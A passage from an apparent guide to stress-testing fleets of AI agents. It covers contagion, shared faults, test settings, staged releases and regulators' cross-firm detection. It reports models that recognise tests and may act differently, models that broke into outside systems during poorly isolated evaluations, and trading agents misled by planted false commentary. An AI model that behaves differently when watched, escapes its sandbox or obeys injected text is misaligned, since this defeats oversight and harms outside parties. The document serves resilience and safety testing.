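Each scenario also needs an extent and a duration, stated precisely enough that two people could each work out the loss and compare answers. "The fare rules are wrong" is too vague to test. A testable version is "From 6 a.m. until noon, the rules allow a £50 refund for any delay over 15 minutes, and all three groups read them."

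### Contagion: how far one failure spreads

A contagion scenario starts with one failed agent. The branching ratio, R (n in the Hawkes process), is the average number of other agents that a failed agent directly causes to fail. If 30 agents read each agent's notes, and each reader has a 5% chance of acting on a mistake in them, R is 30 × 5% = 1.5.

Theorem 2.7 in Nagaraj and Lee gives the size of a large outbreak when the links between agents are random and the fleet is big. Let S be the share of the fleet that the outbreak reaches. An agent has, on average, RS links that would pass the failure to it from agents that have failed. With random links, the chance of having none is exp(−RS). The agents with none are the ones that escape, and they make up 1 − S of the fleet, so

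S = 1 − exp(−RS).

If R is 0.8, the only solution is S = 0 and there is no large outbreak. As in the Hawkes process, one failure grows into a small cluster, here of five agents on average, and then dies out. If R is 1.5, S is about 0.58, so a large outbreak reaches 58% of the fleet. (To solve the equation in a spreadsheet, start with S = 1 on the right and keep putting the answer back in. It gives 0.78, 0.69, 0.64 and so on down to 0.58.)

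Even at R = 1.5, a failure that starts in a random agent has a 42% chance of dying out early. Two such failures would both die out early 17% of the time, so an operator who has seen two small incidents die out has little reason to think that R is below 1.

Dividing the fleet into segments that can't reach one another limits the damage. Suppose the operator makes five equal segments, and each agent still has 30 readers, all in its own segment. R is still 1.5 and an outbreak still reaches 58% of its segment, but that is only 12% of the fleet. The protection depends on the failure starting in only one segment. If outbreaks take hold in two segments, they reach 23% of the fleet, and if they take hold in all five, they reach 58%, as they would without segments. An attacker could start outbreaks in every segment with one password that works everywhere. The same could happen by accident if one agent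 in each segment reads the same bad document. Nagaraj and Lee therefore advise giving segments separate credentials and supply chains.

The result is much better if the operator cuts the links between segments without replacing them. Each agent then keeps about 6 of its 30 readers, and R falls to 0.3. Even a failure in every segment would produce only five small clusters. Theorem 3.3 in the same monograph covers this case, and the two theorems seem to disagree about segmentation only because they make different assumptions about the links. An operator should recount the links a few months after the change, since people tend to add new ones to get their work done.

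Agents can also pass on a failure by persuasion. Suppose shared tools and passwords give an R of 0.8, and requests in plain language add 0.4, for a total of 1.2. A large outbreak would then reach 31% of the fleet, although an audit of the tools alone would have found the fleet safe. Adding the two figures assumes that a persuaded agent goes on to spread the failure by both routes. If it can only persuade others, R is the larger of the two figures, 0.8, and the fleet would be safe.

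Nobody has good estimates of how easily agents persuade one another. Nagaraj and Lee point to a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee. In one version, Hansen and Lee swapped the label colours so that red meant good news, and about a quarter of the models' decisions became errors, although the stated probabilities were the same. That suggests presentation can sway an agent, but the experiment didn't test how agents respond to requests from other agents.

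These figures are rough for a real fleet because links are rarely random. A few agents that all the others read can start a large outbreak at a lower average number of links than random links would require.

### Agents that react to one another

For the remaining family of scenarios, suppose each agent's harm is its own individual harm plus a fraction λ of the average harm of its peers. The fraction λ measures deference, or how much an agent copies what the others do. If individual harm averages μ, the fleet's average harm A satisfies A = μ + λA, which gives

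A = μ/(1 − λ).

This is theorem 2.16. With μ = 1, average harm is 1.25 when deference is 0.2 and 2.5 when it is 0.6.

Constant deference doesn't by itself produce bad days. In a large fleet whose deference is always 0.6, individual errors average out, and the average harm is a high but steady 2.5 every day. Nagaraj and Lee say that anyone who calls interaction a systemic risk has to explain what it amplifies.

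Their theorem 2.18 concerns a fleet whose deference changes. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and their individual errors are independent, but deference rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress. Average harm then doubles from 1.25 on a calm day to 2.5 on a stressed day, however many agents there are. Although the agents share no component, they have a common factor because stress makes them all copy each other more at the same time. If 0.5% of days are stressed, mean harm is about 1.26 and the 99% expected shortfall (the average harm over the worst 1% of days) is about 1.88, because five of the worst ten days in 1,000 are stressed and five are calm.

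Splitting the agents into groups that don't see each other's work reduces this risk, but slowly. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee that used other values, the gap between expected shortfall and the mean fell from 0.121 with one group to 0.023 with 16. This reduction assumes that the groups have their stressed days at different times, but a storm would affect them all at once.

The theorem assumes that deference rises under stress, which is still untested, and that copying others adds harm. An agent that defers to a better-informed peer may make fewer mistakes, so an operator should measure the effect before designing around it. For example, the operator could tell refund agents that their peers are approving 20 percentage points more requests than usual. If the agents' own approvals rise by 4 points, λ is about 0.2, and if they rise by 12 points, it is about 0.6. The operator would run this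 test once in ordinary conditions and once under stress. Nagaraj and Lee suggest creating stress with short deadlines, conflicting information, or instructions that penalize agents for being wrong alone.

Agents may also make the same choice without seeing one another. Reed and colleagues warn that agents at different firms, with overlapping training data and similar models, may converge on the same strategy without colluding. After a storm, the rebooking agents of five airlines could all send passengers to the same morning train, which would not have seats for most of them. According to Reed and colleagues, the financial system's existing safeguards were designed for human failures, and the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

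### Faults that also take out the controls

A shared cause can make simultaneous failures much more common, but operators tend to dismiss these combined scenarios as too unlikely. Suppose a serious fault occurs on 1% of days and the monitor is down on 1% of days. If the two are independent, they coincide on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. But if half of the serious faults also take down the monitor, they coincide on 0.5% of days, or about twice a year. Operators should therefore check whether each shared cause also affects the monitor, the reviewers, the stop switch or the fallback.

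A fault that disables monitoring makes the dashboard look better because alerts drop, as they did when the airline's payment tool stopped confirming refunds. The scenario should state which figures the staff would see each hour, because those figures determine when they would act.

Another scenario should test what happens when reviewers are overloaded. Suppose they can check 100 refunds an hour and normally receive 50, but a fault raises this to 400. If refunds go through when nobody has answered within 15 minutes, about three quarters of them are paid unchecked. If refunds wait for a reviewer, none is paid unchecked, but 600 are waiting after two hours and customers are stuck, much as Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco blackout. The operator should run the scenario with both settings before choosing one.

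### Setting severity without a probability

The Basel Committee asks for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible", but deciding which scenarios qualify takes judgement. For example, nobody knows how often a payment tool will make the same payment three times while reporting errors.

One approach is to use the worst outcome that the system physically allows. The refund agents can't pay out more than £2 million an hour, so a scenario at that rate needs no forecast. It may be so extreme that managers ignore it, though.

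A stress test is often more useful if it increases the severity until the outcome becomes unacceptable and reports that breaking point. The payment fault costs the airline £640,000 in two hours at normal volumes, so the loss reaches £1 million when volumes are 56% above normal. Managers who couldn't put a probability on the fault can easily say whether they have seen days that busy. For contagion, a fleet with R = 0.8 reaches the threshold of 1 if each link becomes 25% more likely to pass on a failure. That is a small margin if a model update could make agents more likely to accept each other's output.

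A scenario is plausible if someone can describe how its conditions would arise and those conditions don't contradict one another. A scenario in which agents make record numbers of bookings while the booking system is down is not plausible. The Basel Committee also asks for a written explanation of any important risk that the scenarios leave out.

Operators should test combinations of moderate faults as well as extreme versions of a single fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of attacks on a single agent, the attack that does the most damage for the effort required is a moderate one that exploits several weaknesses at once. The refund example similarly combines a busy day, a slow tool and an alarm that relies on that tool.

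### Avoiding a repeat of the last crisis

A 2012 International Monetary Fund paper notes that stress tests were criticized for missing many of the vulnerabilities that led to the financial crisis. Operators of AI agents could easily make the same mistake. Every robotaxi company can now think to test for a blackout, but its next serious failure may be unrelated to electricity.

Past incidents are still a good source of scenarios if the operator keeps the mechanism and changes the setting. In San Francisco, a single event made many cars request help from the same people. A refund team can look for events that would make all its agents do the same, such as a change to the fare rules that is ambiguous to the agents.

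It helps to have outsiders challenge the scenarios, because the people who built a fleet have usually defended against the failures they can imagine. The Basel Committee asks for "credible challenge" of a bank's scenarios, assumptions and results. For agents, Nagaraj and Lee want the challengers to be skilled enough to break the system, independent of the team that runs it, and able to block a deployment. The airline could give such a team the inventory and the £1 million target, and ask for the easiest way to reach it. But outsiders read the same incident reports as everyone else, so they may miss the same failures. A language model that proposes scenarios may also share the agents' blind spots, so it shouldn't be the only challenger.

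Automated search can find combinations that nobody suggested. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, define a stress scenario as the most likely set of conditions given that the loss is at or above a threshold. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) similarly looks for the combination of market shocks most consistent with both the chosen outcome and the historical relationships among the shocks. These methods suit banks, which have decades of price data. For a young fleet, the model would be fitted to a record with little stress in it, and could miss links between conditions that appear only under stress.

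A fleet operator can instead search for dangerous combinations of faults without estimating probabilities. The smaller airline's 42 single faults make 819 pairs that involve two different entries, and 9,828 combinations of three. A simulation can try all the pairs and report the smallest combinations that produce the unacceptable outcome. The results depend on how accurate the simulation is, so someone should check a few of them against the real system.

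A coverage record lists every fault and pair of faults, when the operator last tested each one, on which model version, what happened, and why any were left out. An outsider can then quickly see, for example, that nobody has tested a wrong monitoring model since the last update. Full coverage does not prove safety, because the record covers only the dependencies that someone has listed.

For that reason, at least one scenario should have no stated cause. For example, all 1,000 agents have been giving wrong answers since 9 a.m., and at 1 p.m. nobody knows why. The airline then has to show that, without knowing the cause, it can stop the agents, find the affected customers and keep urgent work going.

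## Running stress tests and staged releases

An operator can run the same scenario in several settings, which differ in realism, cost and danger.

In a replay, agents handle past requests with something changed. To test a wrong fare rule, the airline can put the rule into a copy of the file, run last month's refund requests through all three groups and count the requests that every group gets wrong. This takes an afternoon and is safe as long as the agents' tools can't pay anyone. But the log contains only the replies that customers and tools gave to the original agent, so it has no answer if the agent in the test asks a different question. Replay also runs each request separately, so no queue forms.

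A simulation replaces the customers, the tools and sometimes the agents with software. It can produce a storm every day, and it is the only practical way to try all 819 pairs of faults from the smaller airline's inventory. Its results depend on how well the software models each part.

An isolated copy of the fleet runs the real agents and tools on separate machines with fake money, so retries and queues behave much as they do in live use. If 50 agents represent 1,000, they should have a twentieth of the reviewers and of the payment tool's capacity, or the queue that would stop the real fleet won't form. The copy also needs its own account with the model's supplier, because a heavy test on a shared account could use up the live fleet's request limit and cause a real outage.

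In live fault injection, the operator deliberately breaks something while agents serve real customers. The airline could cut off its search tool for five minutes on a quiet morning, with staff standing by. This is the most realistic setting but is acceptable only for mild faults that the operator can reverse quickly.

| Setting | What it leaves out | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replies to new actions, queues | Hours of computing | Almost none |
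| Simulation | Anything nobody modelled | Weeks to build, little to run | Almost none |
| Isolated copy | Real customers, often full scale | A second fleet while it runs | Serious if the isolation fails |
| Live fault injection | Severe faults | Staff on standby | Harm to customers |

The airline could replay most of its 42 single faults, simulate the faults in pairs, test the five worst cases on an isolated copy, and inject only a short outage in live use.

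### Tests that agents recognise and tests that leak

Models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. This suspicion can bias a result either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

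In a fleet test, agents' suspicion that they are being tested is a shared cause of their behaviour. If every copy of a model has this suspicion, repeating the test will reproduce the same bias. An odd error message from the imposed fault may also make agents more suspicious, which would distort a comparison between runs with and without the fault. The operator can search the agents' written reasoning for mentions of testing and check whether they are equally common in both kinds of run. This is only a partial check, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

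In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during badly isolated tests. The tests should have had no internet access, and the models had been told in their instructions that they were offline, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests, so they shared a weakness.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists measures that might have helped, including checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs as it runs, and telling the model which systems it may touch. For refund agents, a simple check is to try sending a real £1 payment from inside the copy and confirm that it fails.

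Correcting poor isolation can take weeks. AISI reported an incident of its own in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### A protocol for testing one shared fault

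The steps below assume an isolated copy, but most of them also apply to a simulation.

1. Run the copy without a fault until its failure rate and queues match the live fleet's.
2. Impose one fault on every agent at the same moment, and change nothing else.
3. Run the same requests in the same order without the fault.
4. Record the joint outcome of each run, such as the largest number of agents failing at once and the money lost before someone stopped them.
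5. Repeat the pair of runs with requests from other days.
6. Stop according to a rule written before the first run.

Pairing the runs greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose the number of failures per run has a standard deviation of 10, mostly because some hours are busier than others. If the runs with and without the fault use different requests, the operator needs about 190 of each to measure the fault's effect to within two failures either way. If using the same requests gives the two runs in each pair a correlation of r = 0.9, about 19 pairs are enough, because the variance of the difference between them is 2 × 10² × (1 − r). Pairs never match perfectly, so the operator should also run the copy twice without the fault to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

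A third kind of run can show whether a fault is worse when it hits all the agents at once. Suppose the payment tool reports false errors for six minutes in every hour. In the shared version, all 1,000 agents get the errors during the same six minutes. In the separate version, each agent gets them during its own randomly chosen six minutes, so about 100 agents are affected at any time. Each agent faces the fault for the same length of time in both versions. If the reviewers cope in the separate version but not the shared one, they are overwhelmed because the agents get the errors at the same time.

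Each run is a single observation of the joint outcome, however many agents take part. If more than 250 agents fail at once in 3 of 20 runs, the estimated chance of such a failure under this fault is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 38%. If it never happens in 60 runs, the chance could still be about 5%. The runs should also cover different conditions, since 60 runs of one quiet Tuesday provide little evidence about how the agents would behave on a holiday weekend.

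The operator should write the stopping rule before testing starts because testers may be tempted to stop when the results look interesting. A tester who checks the results after every ten runs and stops as soon as they are significant at the 5% level has a 19% chance of reporting a nonexistent effect by the hundredth run. Using a threshold of about 1% at each of the ten checks brings the overall chance back to 5%.

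A separate safety rule should end the test immediately if, for example, an agent contacts an address that isn't on the approved list. Someone should check that the stop switch works before introducing the fault.

### Trading agents that read the same false commentary

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) imposed a shared fault on trading agents in a simulated market. They first measured how similarly different models trade. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a line for each model that predicts its trades from the gap. They then correlated the parts of the trades that the lines didn't explain, for all 21 pairs of models.

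Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001), or with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers (p = 0.001). Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.39).

As with the effective number of agents, correlation limits how much averaging helps. One model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging the remainders of any number of such models could not reduce the variance below about 0.010.

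The fitted line used only the price gap, so two good models that both react sensibly to an analyst's warning will have correlated remainders. Some of the rise with capability may therefore reflect shared skill rather than shared mistakes. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, which probably makes the p-values too small.

The result for companies is even weaker. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. That is too few to rule out a company effect, and Kim and colleagues found one in a much larger comparison.

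The market simulation had one asset and ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In each market, the AI traders all ran on the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model) and traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. The error was the average distance between the price and the true value.

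When the agents received an accurate signal of the value, they improved the market. The error fell steadily as AI agents replaced random traders, and was between 1.3 and 2.1 with only AI agents. Models that placed larger orders for a given gap did better. Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times.

In the next experiment, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high. The error now rose with the share of AI agents, reaching five to seven times the error in a market with only random traders. In a comparison condition with eight neutral comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the false comments, only 68% of the Gemini model's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. Each of these conditions had three runs.

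Three runs are enough to show an effect this large, but not to describe a rare outcome. If a market collapsed in a third of runs, the chance of seeing no collapse would be 30% with three runs and 13% with five. All the runs also used the same two jumps in value, so they varied little.

The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in what they read. All the false comments erred in the same direction. Giving each agent its own false comments, some too high and some too low, would have shown how much of the damage came from sharing them. The experiment does show that an agent can trade well with good information and still help wreck the market when a shared source is wrong, which testing each model with accurate data would have missed.

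### Selling by the same rule at the same time

Investment agents may also have rules that make them sell when markets fall. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated agents that manage money for ordinary clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, adjusts the client's portfolio and runs a daily risk check. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from a previous peak.

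Kohli calculates that the agents' views are worth those of about 2.0 independent decision-makers, however many clients there are. The formula is

1 / ((1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)),

where H is the concentration index for model providers, c is the share of the models' views that is common to all providers, and h is the share of an agent's view that is specific to its client. With H = 0.66, c = 0.48 and h = 0.4, the result is 2.0. Even with a huge number of equal providers, it would be only 3.5.

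In the simulation, dividing the clients equally among ten providers made no measurable difference to tail losses. Kohli measured these as the five-day fall in the market, caused by the agents' own trades, that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. The agents' views mostly moved money from one share to another. The whole market fell when the automatic rules made many agents sell everything at once, and those rules responded to the same volatility figures whichever model an agent used.

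The remedies that worked changed the timing and the thresholds of the automatic selling.

| Change | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Give agents different risk settings | −52% (±6) |
| Cap the agents' trading after it passes a limit | −35% (±4) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Kohli ran each simulation with and without the change, keeping the same market history, clients and views. Each row has 18 such pairs except the first, which has six. The combined change had no measurable cost to clients. Among single remedies, different settings worked best against volatility targets (−65%), and slower trading worked best against loss limits (−34%).

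Provider concentration did matter when a fault affected only one provider. Five days of false information at a provider with 80% of the agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% at a provider with 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3% regardless of how clients were divided among providers. Limiting dependence on one provider, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend, therefore protects against that provider's faults but not against a rule that every provider's agents follow.

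The market returns are real data for 1990–2022, but much of the rest is calibrated or assumed. The simulated agents follow rules and are not language models. The value of c comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence that models behave alike. The value of H comes from general chatbot use, which may differ from use for investment. The share of the market that agents manage (5% in the main results) is an assumption, and tail losses rise with it, from 0.62% of the market's value at a 1% share to 2.16% at 15%.

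The figure of 2.0 is also sensitive to h, which has not been measured directly. Kohli varies h from 0.2 to 0.9 elsewhere in the paper. Over that range, with the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives between 1.5 and 12 independent decision-makers.

The finding about providers partly follows from the design of Kohli's model. Kohli gave all the agents the same kinds of risk rule regardless of provider, so changing providers could do little to spread out the selling. If real agents used their own judgement about when to sell, using different AI models could matter more. The 63% reduction stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed 14 other assumptions, but those tests kept the same basic design.

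An automatic rule shared by a fleet can make all its agents act at once. If 1,000 refund agents have a payment fail at the same moment and all retry after exactly 30 seconds, the payment tool gets 1,000 requests in the same second, just as it recovers. If each agent instead waits a random time between 10 and 60 seconds, the tool gets about 20 requests a second. An operator can find such rules by searching the agents' code for fixed delays, thresholds and schedules.

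### Staged releases

In a staged release, the size of the trial group determines which faults it is likely to reveal. Suppose a new version has a fault that affects one task in 10,000, and the fleet handles 500,000 tasks a day. The chance that the fault occurs at least once in n tasks is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Share of the fleet, for one day | Tasks | Chance of at least one case | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
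| 1% | 5,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 99% | 5 |
| 100% | 500,000 | practically 100% | 50 |

The 1% stage will probably miss the fault, and the operator would have to run it for six days to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. Adding a 10% stage is quicker and will almost certainly produce a few cases, with a tenth of the harm of a full release.

Someone also has to notice the new failures. If 1% of tasks fail for ordinary reasons, the 10% stage has about 500 such failures, and five new ones won't stand out in the total. The operator should sort failures by type and look for types that the old version doesn't produce. For comparison, agents still on the old version should handle similar tasks on the same days, since last week's figures may reflect different work. The trial must also measure the right thing, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed.

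Some faults will pass every stage because their trigger isn't present in the trial:

- **Date.** A version released in early March could work perfectly until the clocks change at the end of the month. A password that expires in June causes no trouble in May.
- **Scale.** Suppose the fleet sends reviewers 60 cases an hour, they can handle 100, and each agent on the new version sends twice as many as before. The total is 66 at the 10% stage and 90 when half the fleet has changed, but 120 after the full release.
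- **The outside world.** A trial in a calm week doesn't include a storm, a new law or a supplier's outage. An attacker who finds a weakness may also wait until every agent has it.

The operator can catch many scale problems by multiplying the load from each trial agent by the size of the fleet. The operator also needs to scale up the estimate of contagion. In the earlier fleet with a branching ratio R of 1.5, if only agents on the new version act on mistakes in other agents' notes, R is only 0.15 at the 10% stage. A mistake soon dies out at that stage, but the full release raises R to 1.5 and makes a large outbreak possible. To test the other triggers, the operator can set the clock forward in an isolated copy and replay the requests from a past storm.

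An operator cannot stage a release if the supplier changes the model for everyone at once, which is another reason to avoid the "latest" setting. The operator also needs to keep the old version available and practise switching back to it.

### Why alarms cannot undo irreversible actions

Returning to the old version stops further harm, but it doesn't bring back money that has gone or unsend a confidential file. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem 2.11 deals with actions of this kind. Suppose a shock occurs with probability p and a share g of the fleet is exposed to it. During a shock, each exposed agent takes an irreversible action costing θ with probability φ. Other agents, and all agents at other times, do so with a lower probability φ₀. Prevention of strength c, from 0 to 1, removes that share of the extra risk. For a very large fleet, the expected shortfall per agent is

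θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) × p/(1 − τ).

The proof follows that of the common-shock theorem and also requires p ≤ 1 − τ. Neither the number of agents nor the quality of the alarms appears in the formula.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents can make one irreversible £1,000 transfer a day. On an ordinary day 0.1% of agents make a wrong transfer, and on a shock day 80% do. Shocks occur on 0.5% of days, and τ is 99%.

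| Design | 99% expected shortfall for the fleet |
|---|---|
| Every agent exposed | £400,500 |
| Every agent exposed, with a perfect alarm | £400,500 |
| Half the agents exposed | £200,750 |
| Half exposed, and prevention removes half the extra risk | £100,875 |

The third row applies only if the other half of the fleet has no shocks. If the operator moves those agents to a second supplier with its own independent shocks on 0.5% of days, the expected shortfall goes back to £400,500. A typical shock day then costs half as much, but there are about twice as many. Nagaraj and Lee also note that g isn't fixed if agents can persuade one another to act.

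The result for alarms follows directly from the assumption that an alarm sounds only after the irreversible action. This assumption is true for a single transfer but can be too pessimistic for a fleet. If 800 wrong transfers go out evenly over eight hours, an alarm that stops the agents after 30 minutes prevents 750 of them. In the theorem's terms, the alarm acts as prevention for agents that haven't yet made their transfers. The same alarm prevents none if a scheduled job sends all 800 at 9 a.m.

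An operator can't always know in advance how quickly the actions will happen, so it is safer to change the action itself. If the payment service holds every transfer for an hour before sending it, the 30-minute alarm can stop all 800 transfers in both cases, but every customer waits an hour longer for the money.

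## What regulators can detect across firms

An operator who takes every step described so far still sees only its own fleet. A fault in a popular model can do a little harm at each of many firms, and nobody will notice until someone compares the firms' figures.

Suppose 50 firms each have agents that handle 1,000 refund requests a day. Normally 1% go wrong, so each firm averages 10 failures a day, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and its alarm sounds at 25. Thirty of the firms rent Model A, and its supplier releases an update that raises their failure rate to 1.3%. Those 30 firms now average 13 failures a day, a number that each of them previously reached or exceeded about one day in five. On the day of the update, there is a 94% chance that none of the 50 firms' alarms sounds.

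A regulator with the failure counts from all 50 firms would expect a total of 500 on a normal day and 590 after the update. If the firms have their bad days independently, the standard deviation of the total is 22, and a rise of 90, about four standard deviations, would be strong evidence of a real change. But shared conditions, such as a storm, can make requests harder at every firm on the same day. If these conditions make every firm's failure rate vary by about 10%, the standard deviation of the total is about 55, and a total of 590 or more occurs by chance about one day in 20.

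Comparing the firms with one another removes most of this problem, because a storm affects both groups.

| Average failures per firm | Model A (30 firms) | Other models (20 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 10 |
| After the update | 13 | 10 |
| After the update, in a storm that raises failures by 10% | 14.3 | 11 |

The gap of 3 is about 3.3 times its standard deviation. A single firm would need 12 days of its own records to get evidence this strong, even if nothing else changed in that time. By then the update would have caused about 1,080 extra failures across the 30 firms, up from 90 on the first day.

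A real regulator wouldn't know to look at Model A. If it compared users and non-users of 200 models, tools and data feeds every day, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once every ten days. Adding a second day's figures would raise the gap to 4.7 standard deviations, which is rare enough to act on.

To make the comparison, the regulator needs to know which firms depend on Model A and how often each firm's agents fail. Existing rules provide some information about dependence but very little about failures.

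### Supplier registers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. National regulators collect the registers and pass them to the EU's financial supervisors, who use them to decide which suppliers are critical and need direct oversight. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no company whose main business is AI models.

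A regulator could use these registers to find most of the firms that buy directly from Model A's supplier. Indirect users are harder to find because firms have to list a supplier's subcontractors only if those subcontractors underpin a critical or important function. A bank that rents a chat service for minor customer queries may list the chat company but not the supplier of the model behind it. The standard form also has no category for AI models among its 19 service types, and no field for the model version. The registers can help show which firms might have been exposed to a faulty update, but not which were running it at a given time.

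Britain can regulate a supplier directly if the Treasury designates it a critical third party, meaning that its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then test its resilience and report serious incidents to regulators and the firms affected. This suits a shared model, since one supplier serves all 30 firms in the example. But the Treasury had not used the power by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In *Agents of Change* (2026), the industry body techUK calls for progress on the regime, more openness from technology providers, and more planning by firms for replacing a supplier.

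Older figures suggest that better registers might reveal how heavily firms rely on the same suppliers. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, the three largest suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. A regulator who looked only at models would have underestimated how much the firms depended on the same suppliers.

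### Incident-reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The two laws use much the same definitions.

California law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.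 The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as theft if a person did it.

The faulty refund update meets none of these conditions. Even if it reached 10,000 firms and caused 1,000 wrong £50 refunds at each, the total loss would be £500 million, still below the threshold. Misreading a refund rule also doesn't resemble a crime. And the duty to report falls on the developer, who can see the agents' requests but usually can't tell whether a refund was correct. These laws are meant for catastrophes, so a regulator can't rely on them to detect many small failures.

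Under DORA's reporting rules, a financial firm has to report an incident that affects a critical service and passes at least two of several thresholds, such as 10% of the service's clients, two hours of downtime or €100,000 in costs. Smaller incidents count as one large incident if they have the same apparent cause, occur at least twice within six months and would together pass the thresholds. Firms only have to combine their own incidents, and nobody has to combine failures that occur at many firms on the same day.

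Lowering the thresholds would not help much. If each of the 50 firms had to report any day with 20 or more failures, the regulator would normally receive about one report a week. On the day of the faulty update, it would receive 1.3 reports on average, so the day would hardly stand out. Daily counts from every firm would keep the information that a threshold discards about firms just below it. Each firm could send its count automatically in a short message that also gives the number of tasks, the number of failures of each type and the model version.

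In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed and colleagues argue more broadly that reviewing failures after the event is an ineffective way to manage the risks of autonomous AI, and that regulation needs to cover developers and other suppliers. The firm that uses an agent would remain mainly responsible, but each supplier would also answer for the risks it knows about and can control.

### The same test for every firm

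A regulator can also create its own data by giving every firm the same tasks and recording the results in a failure matrix with one column per firm. Suppose agents at 50 firms each fail 5% of 200 tasks. If their failures were independent, there would be only a 3% chance of finding even one task that ten or more firms failed. A task that 28 firms fail therefore needs explaining, but it may just be hard. If 24 of the 30 firms using Model A fail it and only 4 of the other 20 do, difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, and the regulator should look for something that the 30 firms share.

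The comparison works only if firms submit the agents they actually use. A firm that knows the date of the test could prepare a more careful version for it. The regulator could ask for the test at a few hours' notice and check the tested configuration against the firm's live logs. It should also keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, because if every firm corrects its agents against the same cases, their remaining failures could become more alike.

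For now, firms' own tests are a poor substitute. KPMG (2026) reports that more than nine in ten banking executives say their bank could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but around half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG sells advice on this, so it has an interest in finding banks unprepared, but a bank that has never tested its plan still has little basis for confidence in it.

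### Pooled counts without client data

Firms may refuse to share failure counts because a competitor or a journalist could get hold of them. A method called secure aggregation lets a regulator learn the total without learning any firm's count. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its count and the other subtracts.

| Firm | True count | Shared with firm 1 | Shared with firm 2 | Shared with firm 3 | Number sent |
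|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | – | +40 | +25 | 78 |
| 2 | 9 | −40 | – | +60 | 29 |
| 3 | 14 | −25 | −60 | – | −71 |

The numbers the firms send add up to 36, the same total as the true counts, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. In practice, the secret numbers are far larger than the counts, so a firm's message reveals almost nothing. Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) developed a version for training models on people's phones that still works if some participants drop out.

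For the refund example, the regulator would collect one total from the firms on Model A and another from the rest. If each firm also sent the square of its count in the same way, the regulator could calculate how much the counts varied between firms. It should not publish totals for very small groups, because in a group of two, each firm could work out the other's count.

Secure aggregation doesn't help if firms count different things. One firm may record a failure when a customer complains and another when an auditor finds a mistake. The regulator needs a common definition of failure. It also needs permission to inspect a few firms' records at random, because it can't spot a false count in a total.

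The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system sends one analysis program to insurers and health systems, which run it on their own patient records and return summary results. This lets the agency look for side effects in millions of patients without holding their records. A financial regulator could similarly send firms a program that counts failures by model version, which would also resolve much of the inconsistency in how firms define failures.

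### What central banks have done so far

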